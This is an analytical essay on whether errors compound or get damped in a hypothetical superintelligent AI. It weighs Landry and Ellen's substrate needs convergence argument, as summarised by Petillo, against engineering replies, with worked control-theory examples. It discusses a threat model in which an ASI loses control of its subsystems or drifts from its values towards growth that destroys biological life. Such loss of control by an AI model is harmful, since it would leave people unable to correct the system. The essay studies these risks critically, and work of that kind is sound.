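# Do small errors accumulate or get corrected in highly capable autonomous AI systems?

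## The claim that errors accumulate, and the reply that they are damped

An autonomous AI system repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out, without a person approving each step. It makes small mistakes at every stage. Its sensors are noisy and register only part of the scene. It predicts the results of its actions with a world-model, a simplified internal account of how the world works. Its actuators (the motors, commands or payments through which it acts) have effects slightly different from the planned ones. Some writers on AI safety expect that in a system far more capable than people, these mistakes would grow until the system lost control of its own parts. Others expect such a system to keep them small, as engineers already do in other complicated machines.

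The dispute is about unintended errors in a system whose goals may be perfectly good. Such a system is an optimiser, meaning that it searches for the actions that score highest on some goal. A superintelligence, or ASI, is a hypothetical AI able to shape world events and maintain itself without people. It would presumably consist of many subsystems, each doing its own work, such as programs, copies of a model, delegated agents or machines. Any action a subsystem takes may have side effects, which are results other than the one it aimed for.

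### The argument from limits

The claim that errors accumulate comes from Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen. The most compact statement of it is *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary of their case that Will Petillo wrote, with editing help from Ellen, for LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. Petillo takes no position on whether the case is right. He questions an assumption he finds in most work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals compatible with human ones. The assumption is that an ASI with no rival of similar strength will bring about whatever state of the world it aims for, within the limits of physics. Petillo considers what follows if this is false. Alignment would then also have to ensure that a system which starts out safe stays safe at scale and over the long term.

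Petillo summarises a theory called substrate needs convergence. A system's substrate is the physical material it runs on. According to the theory, selection among the parts of a self-maintaining AI would push it towards growth that destroys biological life. Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps, and the first two concern error. Premise 1 is that any system, including an ASI, is fundamentally limited in how fully it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment. Premise 2 is that machinery that modifies itself, by repair, upgrade or replication, inevitably has effects that even an ASI cannot foresee.

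In support, Petillo argues that no amount of intelligence would let a system predict all the relevant consequences of an action, just as none would make perpetual motion or faster-than-light travel possible. Sensors and actuators are limited and noisy, and models have to simplify. He adds that the errors grow as a system affects the whole world, gains more interacting components and has to account for more complicated feedback loops.

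The limits themselves are hard to dispute. The claim about scale is separate, and Petillo asserts it without measurements. He also doesn't specify what kind of growth he means. Suppose a thousand machines each err by about one unit a day. If their errors are independent, the overshoots and undershoots partly cancel, and the typical total is about 32 units, the square root of a thousand. If they all err in the same direction, the total is about 1,000. Neither case involves compounding, in which existing errors produce further errors. A larger system could make more mistakes of every sort without compounding any of them, but the argument that small errors end in loss of control depends on compounding.

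### The reply from engineering

One commenter on the post accepted that some error is nearly inevitable but argued that small errors need not compound until the system fails. People, "flawed and limited though we are", run many systems with very low failure rates. An operator can also run a system below its limits and use the spare resources for backups and safety measures that cancel small errors as they arise. Since building and maintaining these protections takes intelligence, the commenter expected control to be easier for an ASI than for people.

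In engineering, damping means counteracting errors so that they shrink over time. This is usually done through feedback, which is measuring the result of an action and adjusting the next one accordingly. Redundancy means having several components do the same job, so that the system still works if one fails. It is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several redundant components fail together.

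Another commenter argued that an ASI that let its errors grow out of control would have spent too little of its processing on detecting and correcting them, which would be a strange defect in a superintelligence. Petillo agreed that its competence would fall short, but said the task is impossible in principle, so reallocating resources would not help. He added that the arguments he was summarising do not depend on infinite time or on timescales too long to matter. Whether more monitoring would help depends partly on coverage, the share of errors that a monitor can detect at all. A monitor with poor coverage will miss the same errors however much computing power it has.

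The appeal to existing engineering also has a gap. The systems with very low failure rates are mostly ones that people designed to be controllable, and their designs stay fixed for long periods. A defender of the theory made this point in the same exchange. He granted that computers correct bit errors very reliably and that backups work well in aeronautics, where the code is not constantly changing. He then asked how the same methods would fare in a large neural network or a fully automated economy, where the running code changes with every new input and the hardware changes as machines assemble more machines. He also argued that more intelligence means more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. These differences give reason to doubt the analogy, but neither they nor the commenter's examples show whether error correction would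 work at the larger scale.

### Where the two sides part

Petillo replied that the commenter had rejected premise 5 but had not challenged premises 1 and 2. He conceded that if premise 5 is false, the rest of the argument fails. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since neither side claims that an ASI would be free of error.

Premise 5 compares two quantities. One is the control an ASI would need in order to preserve its goal-directed subsystems against evolutionary pressure. The other is the most control that a system of any kind could ever have. According to the premise, the control needed is always the larger of the two. When Petillo returns to the premise later in the post, he words it differently: the control an ASI needs to preserve its *values* exceeds the control possible. The two versions are not equivalent. Loss of control of a subsystem is a state in which a part acts against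 the purposes of the whole and the whole can no longer correct, replace or stop it. An ASI could suffer this in a few places and keep its values, provided the damage stayed local. Losing its values would be a case of drift, a gradual unintended change in a system's goals or behaviour, and drift could occur with every subsystem still obeying orders. (How selection might drive such changes, which is the business of premises 3, 4 and 6, is a matter for the section on errors that change the system itself.)

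Petillo describes the shortfall as a difference in kind. He argues that control breaks down in some domains, and that the tasks that would call for an ASI lie inside them. He says a proof is beyond the scope of the post, where he aims to show that the argument is plausible. Commenters agreed that premise 5 was the crux, and one asked for a link to the proof. A defender of the theory answered that the reasoning uses an unfamiliar formal language and that readers would first have to spend time on the premises, then offered another informal summary. Petillo nonetheless states without qualification, in the introduction to his series *Substrate Needs Convergence*, that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle, a claim that needs a proof this exchange does not contain.

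The post does offer an intuition about prediction in support of premise 5. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a physicist can calculate the pressure in a closed container without following any single molecule. By contrast, a simulation of three bodies orbiting one another in space is easy to write, but the slightest inaccuracy in the starting positions grows exponentially, and the simulated paths soon diverge from the real ones. Petillo asks whether the world an ASI acts on is more like the gas or the three bodies.

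The comparison with chaos is useful, but it concerns prediction from a starting point without intervention. Control adds new measurements along the way. Spacecraft navigators do not need to know a craft's path years in advance if they can regularly measure its position and fire its thrusters to correct errors faster than they grow. Chaos therefore increases the amount of control a system needs, but whether it needs more than is available remains an open question.

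Petillo later tried to condense the dilemma into a line of algebra, which appears among *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here x is the AI's capability, y is its effect on the world (positive is good), a is the rate at which the power of its control system scales, and b is the rate at which the surface that needs controlling scales. If a is 1 and b is 1.1, a capability of 100 gives a y of about 100 − 158, or −58, and higher capability makes the result worse. If the two exponents are swapped, y is about +58. The formula makes clear that the two sides would have to find out which exponent is larger, because that determines whether the effect is good or bad. Petillo gives no values for either exponent.

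### Two meanings of failure

After the exchange, Petillo suspected that he and the commenter had different kinds of failure in mind, so he wrote a second post, *Lenses of Control*, to distinguish them. In what he calls wide-to-narrow control, a designer surveys a domain, picks a goal within it and builds a system to reach that goal. The system fails if it misses the goal by some margin. In narrow-to-wide control, the designer focuses on a small part of reality and builds something with consequences far outside it. The system fails if it does what the designer wanted but its wider effects do harm.

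Jet aircraft illustrate the difference. Engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes, but they have put much less effort into preventing the harm aviation does to the rest of society or into making the technology more beneficial. Petillo's larger example is the plough, which produced more food, as intended, but also contributed to dense populations, surpluses controlled by elites, social stratification and large-scale war. Those changes created new demands, which drove further invention.

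Petillo allows that the sceptics may be right about the kind of error they discuss, but says the theory concerns the other kind. The concession matters because the commenter's low failure rates measure how often systems miss their own goals. It also changes what premise 5 has to establish. By Petillo's account, engineers made comparatively little effort to control the social harms of jets, so the example shows harm that went largely unmanaged. Harm that persisted despite efforts to manage it would be better evidence for the premise. An ASI whose goals included human welfare would have a reason to count the wider effects of its actions as errors and work against them.

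Petillo anticipates the reply that errors are damped. He imagines an aligned AI acting more tentatively, offsetting old side effects with new actions and updating its model as it goes, so that the world settles towards a good state as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. He gives two answers. First, a model of an action's full consequences would have to include the whole world and the system itself, so any actual model must simplify, and in a chaotic world the resulting inaccuracies may compound. Second, unforeseen effects change the environment, which gives the system unfamiliar inputs, on which it makes further errors. The second answer describes an actual mechanism for compounding, but Petillo does not estimate how strong it is compared with the corrections working against it. Beyond these answers, he relies on selection among the system's parts.

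### A test for growth or damping

A simple equation makes the disagreement more exact:

next error = growth factor × present error + new noise

The error is the distance between where the system is and where it should be. Each step multiplies the existing error by the growth factor, which shrinks the error if it is below 1 and enlarges it if it is above 1. The new noise is the fresh mistakes, which never stop arriving if premises 1 and 2 hold. In the cases that follow, these mistakes are independent of one another and have an average of zero and a variance of 1, so a typical one has a size of about 1.

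At a growth factor of 0.9, the system removes a tenth of the existing error at each step. The variance of the error at the next step is 0.81 times its present variance, plus 1 for the new mistake. The variance levels off at 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3, so the error stays at a standard deviation of about 2.3 even though the system keeps making mistakes.

When the growth factor is exactly 1, old errors neither shrink nor grow. The variance of the total error rises by 1 at each step, so after 10,000 steps the standard deviation is 100.

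If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.01, an initial error of 1 grows to about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, even without new noise. New noise makes the result worse, because each error it adds grows in the same way.

| Growth factor | A single error of 1, after 1,000 steps | Standard deviation from noise alone, after 100 steps | Standard deviation from noise alone, after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
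| 0.9 | practically 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1.01 | about 21,000 | 18 | about 148,000 |

After 100 steps the rows for 1 and 1.01 still look rather alike, so a short trial may not show whether an error is wandering or growing exponentially. Better components help much less when the factor is above 1. Cutting the noise to a tenth permanently cuts the settled error to a tenth at 0.9, but at 1.01 it only delays a large error by about 230 steps.

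The equation also gives a meaning to "control needed" and "control available". Suppose uncorrected errors grow by 5 per cent a step. If corrections remove 3 per cent of the existing error each time, the growth factor is about 1.02 and the error still grows without limit. If they remove 10 per cent, the factor is about 0.95 and the error shrinks. The control needed is the removal of slightly less than 5 per cent a step, and the control available is whatever the system can detect and undo. In these terms, premise 5 amounts to the claim that, for a system with the reach of an ASI, no achievable correction gets the growth factor below 1 for the errors that matter. The commenter claims that greater intelligence makes correction stronger.

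A single growth factor is a simplification. Corrections have a maximum strength, so a system may damp small errors but fail to control large ones. It may also damp the errors it measures while errors it doesn't measure grow. For example, a jet's autopilot can hold its course with a growth factor well below 1, but that factor doesn't measure the harm aviation does to society, which needs a separate equation. The following sections explain what sets the growth factor for each mechanism, beginning with noise in sensors and actuators.

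## Noise in sensors and actuators under feedback

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lists noise in sensors and actuators among the limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, has exact results on how much error this noise leaves and under what conditions the error grows.

### One loop, step by step

In each cycle of a feedback loop, a sensor measures a quantity, an estimator works out the quantity's likely true value, and an actuator applies a correction. The next cycle's measurement includes any error the actuator made. If a motor moves a part 9 millimetres instead of 10, the missing millimetre shows up in the next reading like any other deviation.

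Take a quantity that should stay at zero, such as a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, and suppose that any deviation doubles at each step unless something corrects it. A deviation of 1 millimetre becomes 2²⁰ millimetres after 20 steps, which is just over a kilometre. With correction, two equations describe the loop:

x′ = 2x + u + w

y = x + v

Here x is the current deviation, x′ is the deviation one step later, u is the correction and y is the sensor's reading. The term w covers the actuator's errors and any external disturbances, and v is the sensor's noise. Both w and v have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 mm², and are independent from step to step.

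The crudest controller takes each reading at face value and applies u = −2y. The next deviation is then

x′ = 2x − 2(x + v) + w = w − 2v

The old deviation cancels out, leaving one fresh disturbance plus twice one sensor error. Their combined variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so a typical deviation is about 2.2 millimetres, whether after one step or a million. The instability amplifies each sensor error only once, because the resulting deviation shows up in the next reading and the next correction removes it.

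### The best possible estimate

A controller can do slightly better by allowing for the noise in every reading. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) derives an equation for the variance of the optimal estimate's error, and from it the weights for the optimal estimator. Engineers call this estimator the Kalman filter.

In the example, let P be the variance of the deviation just before a reading. The filter multiplies the reading by P ÷ (P + 1), which leaves an uncertainty with variance P ÷ (P + 1). Doubling a deviation multiplies its variance by 4, and the new disturbance adds 1. Once the loop has settled, P no longer changes, so

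P = 4P ÷ (P + 1) + 1

This rearranges to P² − 4P − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is 2 + √5, or about 4.24. The weight on each reading is 0.81, and the correction is 1.62 times the reading instead of twice. Each step now carries over 2 − 1.62 = 0.38 of the old deviation, but less sensor noise gets into the loop and the total is smaller.

The gain is modest, with a typical deviation falling from 2.24 to 2.06 millimetres. If the noise follows a bell curve, no estimator can do better. Greater intelligence would help this loop only by finding a better sensor or a quieter actuator. Petillo is therefore right that noise sets a minimum error, but that minimum doesn't rise with time, as it would if errors compounded.

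The sensor and the actuator may also have to communicate with the controller over unreliable links. *Control Over Noisy Forward and Reverse Channels* (Yüksel and Başar, 2011) studies loops with noise on both links. Its criterion for stability is that the state has an invariant distribution, one that stays the same over time. This criterion is appropriate for a noisy system because the error never goes to zero.

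### How much a sensor has to report

There is a hard limit on how little information a loop can run on. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilise an unstable linear system only if its sensor channel carries enough bits per step:

R > Σ log₂ |λ|

R is the average number of bits per step, and the sum runs over the system's unstable growth factors λ, those larger than 1 in size. The example has one such factor, 2, so the channel must carry more than 1 bit per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) traces the theorem's history. Sekhar Tatikonda, whose doctoral thesis was *Control under communication constraints* (2000), proved a general version with his supervisor Sanjoy Mitter. Nair and Evans extended the result to systems with noise in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback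 data rates* (2005).

The reason for the limit is easy to see. Suppose the controller can narrow the deviation down only to a range of width L. A message with M possible values cuts the range to L ÷ M. The system's dynamics then double it, and a bounded disturbance widens it by some amount c:

next width = (2 ÷ M) × L + c

This has the same form as the error equation in the previous section, with a growth factor of 2 ÷ M. With two possible messages (1 bit), the factor is exactly 1 and the uncertainty widens by c at every step. With three messages (about 1.6 bits), the factor is ⅔ and the width settles at 3c. With 256 messages (8 bits), it settles at 1.008c, and more bits would barely reduce it.

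A million quantities that each double at every step would need a little over a million bits per step, or about 125 kilobytes. Quantities that shrink by themselves add nothing to the requirement. A linear system with n variables has n growth factors, no matter how many interactions connect the variables. Interactions can make those factors larger, but the requirement rises only with their logarithms. This bears on the argument, in the exchange with Petillo's commenters, that interactions multiply faster than components.

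A controller can also stabilise a system whose growth factor varies unpredictably from step to step. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that does this with a limited number of bits.

Unreliable channels are a bigger problem. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over many noisy channels, the deviation of an unstable system has at best a power-law tail, so very large deviations are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the doubling system loses one reading in ten at random. Ten losses in a row have a probability of one in ten billion and multiply the deviation by about a thousand. At ten readings a second, that happens once every few decades. If the system loses a quarter of its readings or more, the variance becomes infinite. An average taken over a short trial would not show this, because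 the vehicle is near the middle of its lane most of the time.

### Delay

So far each correction has acted on a fresh reading. Suppose now that it arrives one step late, and that the controller still applies minus twice the reading. Without any noise at all, an initial deviation of 1 millimetre develops as follows:

1, 2, 2, 0, −4, −8, −8, 0, 16, …

The controller keeps correcting for a deviation that has already changed, so it overshoots by more each time. No other fixed multiple of the late reading would work, because any multiple small enough to avoid the growing swings is too small to stop the doubling.

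The remedy is to predict. The controller remembers the correction it has just made and uses its model to calculate where the quantity must be by now. The variance of this forecast's error is the 4.24 found above. The error then doubles before the correction takes effect, which gives a variance of

4 × 4.24 + 1 ≈ 17.9

A typical deviation is now 4.2 millimetres, about twice what it was. Each further step of delay roughly doubles it again, to about 2.2 metres at ten steps. The error is still bounded, but the bound is too large to keep a vehicle in its lane. Delay also makes the loop depend on its model, because the controller needs a forecast when its readings are late.

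### Suppressing one error amplifies another

Delay is one of several limits on how fast a feedback loop can respond. Hendrik Bode found that under any such limit, reducing errors that change at some speeds makes errors that change at other speeds worse.

Delayed feedback can cancel a steady disturbance but amplify one that changes quickly. For example, a controller might see each disturbance one step late and subtract it from the next one. If the disturbance is steady at +1, the error is zero. If it alternates between +1 and −1, each correction has the wrong sign, and the error is twice as large as it would be without the controller.

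Bode's integral makes this general. Let S(ω) be the loop's sensitivity at frequency ω, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance that oscillates at that frequency. Below 1 the loop suppresses the disturbance, and above 1 it amplifies it. Frazzoli (2011), in *Lecture 16*, proves that for any controller that stabilises the system, provided the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

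∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × Σ p

The integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards, and the sum is over the rates p at which the system's unstable parts grow. If nothing in the loop is unstable, the right-hand side is zero, and suppression at some frequencies exactly balances amplification at others. An unstable system always has more amplification than suppression. The engineer Gunter Stein made this the theme of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. In the published version, Stein (2003) compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who moves dirt from place to place but never gets rid of any.

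Stein argues that hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, and that the amplification has to fit below it. Without that limit, a designer could in theory spread the amplification so thinly over an endless range of high frequencies that it did no harm. If the designer spreads it as evenly as possible below the limit, its level is e^(πp/Ω), where Ω is the available bandwidth.

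When a person balances a stick on a hand, a lean grows at a rate p = √(g ÷ L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the length of the stick, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles a second, or 12.5 radians a second.

| Length of stick | Time for a small lean to double | Least achievable amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.22 s | 2.2 |
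| 30 cm | 0.12 s | 4.2 |
| 10 cm | 0.07 s | 12 |

When the amplification is large, even a slight imperfection in the balancing makes the loop unstable, which is why people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

Stein applied the same calculation to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings whose pitch error doubled in about 0.12 seconds. He found that with an available bandwidth of 40 radians a second, no controller could fully meet the usual military safety margins, though several design teams had spent a long time looking for one. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption, and it completed 374 flights. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025), a NASA study, confirmed Stein's general conclusion but disputed the origin of his bandwidth figure. For example, Stein had blamed the bending of the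 airframe, which NASA's documents place at about 70 radians a second.

Grauer's models of the X-29 also show the phase margin shrinking as the instability grows. The phase margin measures how much extra lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable, and the usual requirement is 45 degrees. At low speed, errors grew at a rate of 1.5 per second and the aircraft's main control system had a margin of 49 degrees. At nine tenths of the speed of sound, errors grew at 5.1 per second and the margin was 35 degrees.

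Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate at which errors grow. By that rule, a person balancing a stick needs one more than 6 metres long.

### Corrections of limited strength

Every actuator has a maximum output, so feedback that corrects small errors can fail to correct large ones. Suppose the actuator in the doubling example can correct at most 10 millimetres per step. Feedback can then shrink only deviations smaller than 10 millimetres. A deviation of 9 shrinks to 8, then 6, then 2, but a deviation of 11 grows to 12, then 14, 18 and 26, even with the actuator at full strength.

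Noise can carry the system over that boundary by chance. If the noise follows a bell curve and a typical deviation is 2.06 millimetres, the deviation exceeds 10 millimetres about once in a million steps. With an actuator twice as strong, it exceeds the new limit of 20 millimetres less than once in a billion billion steps. This supports the commenter who proposed running systems below their limits, because doubling the reserve makes the risk of failure from ordinary noise negligible. But the calculation depends heavily on the bell curve, and a system with lost readings or occasional large shocks benefits much less from the same reserve.

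Limits on an actuator's speed have the same effect as limits on its strength. A prototype of the Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed on landing in February 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as the control program required. According to Stein, the manufacturer redesigned the program, but a second Gripen crashed from similar causes in August 1993, and only the next redesign succeeded.

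Stein also explains the 1986 Chernobyl disaster this way, in an account he calls very simplified. The reactor was stable at full power but unstable at low power, where steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Operators let the power fall well below the permitted minimum, withdrew nearly all the control rods and switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When steam began to build up, the controller drove in the available rods at full speed, but their effect was too small and came too late. Stein estimates that the instability was no faster than that of a 10-foot stick, which a person can balance easily, but the controller could not contain it because its actuators had no reserve left.

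### A model that is slightly wrong

The remaining condition concerns the world-model. In the 1960s engineers began to combine the Kalman filter with a rule for choosing the best correction given its estimate, and called the result an LQG regulator. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström list the space programme and aircraft design among its uses, and note that good models were often available there. They also report that when the controller can measure every variable directly, a suitable choice of cost function keeps the loop stable even if the actuator is only half as strong as the model assumes, or stronger than assumed by any amount.

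Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what guarantee survives when the controller has to rely on a Kalman filter. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His proof is a counterexample with two variables and one sensor. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by the strength in the model, so that m = 1 when the model is right. One condition for stability is

m < 1 + 1 ÷ (d × f)

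where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The number σ is the strength of the disturbances the designer expects, and q is the weight the designer puts on accuracy relative to effort. If both are 1, the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is about 6 per cent stronger than the model assumes. If both are 100, an excess of 0.7 per cent is enough, and at 10,000 an excess of 0.01 per cent. By raising the two numbers, Doyle could make the tolerance as small as he liked. Each of these controllers is optimal if the model is exactly right.

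Not all optimal controllers are as fragile as the one in the counterexample. In the doubling example, the loop with the Kalman filter stays stable for any m between 0.62 and 1.85. One step of delay narrows the range to between 0.81 and 1.31, because the controller then relies on its forecasts. Doyle concluded that designers must test the tolerance of each design, and he suggested designing the filter as if there were more noise than there is as a partial remedy. The controller is then less accurate in the expected conditions but may tolerate more error in the model. An optimiser that judges its own controllers only by their predicted performance would have no reason to accept that loss of accuracy.

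### What noise can and cannot do to a larger system

Noise cannot support premise 5 in Petillo's summary, that the control an ASI needs always exceeds the control available. The error from noise stays bounded in any feedback loop that responds fast enough, has enough spare strength and uses an accurate enough model. These conditions can fail, as they did in the Gripen and at Chernobyl, and they are harder to meet the faster errors grow. Engineers can calculate them in advance for an aircraft, but nobody has published how fast the worst errors would double, or how late corrections would arrive, for a system that acts on the whole world.

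The guarantees also have limits outside the laboratory. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* notes that the data-rate formula carries over to nonlinear systems near a resting point, but keeping such a system near a point is a fundamentally different problem from returning it there from any starting state. Every calculation above assumed that a sensor measures the quantity that matters. Without that measurement, the deviation doubles at each step and again passes a kilometre after 20 steps, however good the actuator is.

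## Simplified world-models and side effects nobody measures

The control loops in the previous section had at most a handful of variables, and sensors measured the ones that mattered. A system that acts on the whole world has to leave most of it out of its model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that such a system is part of its environment, so it is smaller than the environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. This also limits what it can learn. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of possible worlds and discards those that the observations contradict. A system too small to store even one correct candidate can at best settle on one that is wrong in some respect.

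### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially until they differ as much as the system allows. If the error in a forecast doubles every T years, the forecast stays useful for

horizon = T × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Suppose errors in the predicted position of a planet orbiting two stars double every year, and a forecast is useless once it is off by a million kilometres. An astronomer who measures the position to within a kilometre can predict about 20 years ahead. Measuring to within a metre adds only ten years, because an error a thousand times smaller takes about ten more doublings to grow as large. Measuring to within a millimetre adds another ten. A 100-year forecast would require measuring the position to within less than a millionth of the width of a proton.

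Even this formula may overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, so each refinement of the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before, and no refinement can extend it past a certain limit. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a discussion page from a research project on the future of AI, puts that limit at about 10 days.

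The same page compares three games to explain what intelligence can add. Almost everyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and computers play chess far better than people. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns, because the bounces are chaotic. A machine could still beat a person at pinball without seeing further ahead, by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

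Chaos may also make people hard to forecast. According to AI Impacts, chaos in networks of neurons typically develops in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original in its chaotic parts. Much human behaviour is still predictable, and rules of thumb may predict it better than a detailed simulation would, just as historical averages beat a detailed weather model beyond the forecast horizon.

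Petillo's contrast between a gas and three orbiting bodies concerns whether averages can replace detailed forecasts. In a later post, *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, he argues that the world is more like the three bodies. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts the course of a galactic civilisation and steers it with a few gentle nudges. Petillo argues that an AI's control system would attempt the same task without Seldon's advantage, because in the real world chaos does not smooth out at large scales. He expects the system's models to stay wrong in major ways however often it updates them. Gentle nudges would then be too weak to keep events on course, and forceful ones would have even larger unintended consequences.

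One reader replied that chaos is certain but bounded. Nobody knows what weather New York will have a month from now, but it will almost certainly not be five hundred tornadoes, and builders can make buildings that withstand nearly any weather the city could get. Petillo accepted this as a real point of disagreement. He asked whether the bounds stay so narrow when a system has to predict how the world will settle after the system releases a new technology, including the effects on its own learning and values. The reader's example is weak here because builders know the range of New York's weather from a long record, and no such record exists for a new technology.

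Many systems fall between the gas and the three bodies. *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage et al., 2011) uses forests as an example. Ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species in a whole forest, but often can't predict which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy. But Beckage and colleagues doubt that most ecosystems behave like a gas, because local interactions matter too much.

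Averages can also go wrong when the model itself is slightly off. A standard equation for an animal population is

x′ = r × x × (1 − x)

where x is this year's population as a share of the most the habitat could hold, x′ is next year's, and r is the rate of growth. At r = 3.83 the population settles into a cycle of three values, about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. At r = 3.82 it never settles, and wanders irregularly over most of its range. An ecologist who underestimates r by 0.3 per cent will be wrong about next year by at most 0.0025, but will predict the wrong long-run pattern altogether. Counting this year's animals more precisely would not help, although comparing each year's forecast with the outcome would eventually correct r.

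### Steering without seeing far

A system can be controlled even when it can't be forecast far ahead. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern with very small adjustments. Chaotic motion passes close to many unstable patterns, each of which the system would repeat forever if undisturbed. Their method is to pick one of these patterns, wait until the system comes near it, and then nudge the system back towards it on every pass.

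For example, the population equation at r = 3.9 has a balance point at about 0.744, where the population would stay the same from year to year. The population doesn't stay there by itself, because each step multiplies a small deviation by 1.9 and reverses its sign. Suppose a manager can change r by at most 1 per cent, perhaps by adjusting the food supply.

1. The manager waits until the population comes within 0.0039 of the balance point, which typically takes of the order of a hundred steps.
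2. The manager then raises or lowers r by about ten times the deviation. This cancels nearly all of the next deviation and leaves less than 0.0002.
3. The next correction can be much smaller, and the manager repeats the procedure each year.

Without the corrections, the deviation would spread across much of the range in about seven steps, but the controller only needs to forecast one step ahead. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke also pointed out that a controller can estimate the behaviour near the chosen pattern from measurements, without knowing the system's equations. Ditto, Rauseo and Spano soon used the method to steady a chaotically swaying metal ribbon (*Experimental control of chaos*, 1990).

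These results show that small pushes can keep some chaotic systems on a predictable course. The system's sensitivity helps, because a small push has a large effect. The results do not show that the method would work on a whole society. The ribbon was unstable in very few ways, and the controller could measure its state but could only choose among patterns the ribbon already produced. A system that is unstable in many ways may take far too long to come near a desirable pattern, and nobody has shown that a society's reachable patterns include one compatible with human welfare.

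### When predictions build on predictions

A planner often needs to look more than one step ahead. It can do so by feeding each prediction back into the model as the next starting point, which produces a sequence called a rollout. Suppose that a single prediction is wrong by at most ε, and that the model never makes the gap between two states more than K times larger in one step. If the rollout is off by eₙ after n steps, the next step enlarges that error to at most K × eₙ and adds a fresh mistake:

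eₙ₊₁ ≤ K × eₙ + ε

Starting from an exact measurement, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + K) after two and ε(1 + K + K²) after three. After n steps, the sum comes to

eₙ ≤ ε × (Kⁿ − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

K acts as the growth factor, but it describes the worst case, and actual errors partly cancel. If K is exactly 1, the bound is n × ε. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

| K | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
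|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.87 | about 4 million |

A system with K = 1.2 can avoid the large errors by measuring the world again and replanning every 5 steps. Its forecasts are then never off by more than 0.07, however long it operates. If each new measurement is off by up to 0.01, the limit rises to 0.10.

Developers usually train a world-model on real sequences, but during a rollout it receives its own slightly wrong outputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Its K can be much larger on such inputs, a difficulty that the bound partly hides. *Self Forcing* (Huang et al., 2025) addressed this in video generation by having the model build each training sequence from its own earlier frames, so that it learns to continue from imperfect ones.

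Recent systems that plan with learned world-models mostly keep their rollouts short. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer practises on imagined sequences of about 15 steps and uses a learned estimate of long-term value for everything beyond them. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025) describes robot arms controlled with a world-model trained on video, which replanned from a new observation after each action. The paper lists the build-up of errors in longer rollouts among the obstacles to planning further ahead. When Google DeepMind announced its Genie 3 model in 2025, it also named accumulating inaccuracies as a difficulty in generating an explorable scene frame by frame, and reported that the model's scenes stayed largely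 consistent for several minutes.

Rollout error therefore compounds, as Petillo says in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Measuring and replanning stop the error from growing, but a system that looks only 5 steps ahead will not predict harm that appears at step 20, and by then it may be unable to undo it. An estimate of long-term value, such as Dreamer's, can account for such harm when the consequences resemble ones the system has met before.

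### A model of the wrong variables

Measurements can correct errors only in the variables a system measures. In the same comments, Landry distinguishes an inaccurate model from a model of the wrong variables. An inaccurate model contains the relevant variables but has some of their values or relationships wrong, so its predictions disagree with the measurements and the system can use the disagreement to improve it. A model of the wrong variables may agree with every measurement the system takes, because none of them covers what is missing. Landry calls this an abstraction problem, different in kind from the modelling problem, and argues that adding more layers of control does not solve it.

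Landry's example is the door panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. He imagines a worker who forgot the bolts because of a text message, and an inspector distracted by a quarrel at home. He jokes that Boeing would have to control its workers' private lives to rule out such causes. US investigators instead found that workers had removed the panel to allow a repair nearby and put it back without four bolts. Nobody made the required record of the removal. The factory quality system's model included only recorded removals, so no inspector checked the panel after it was put back.

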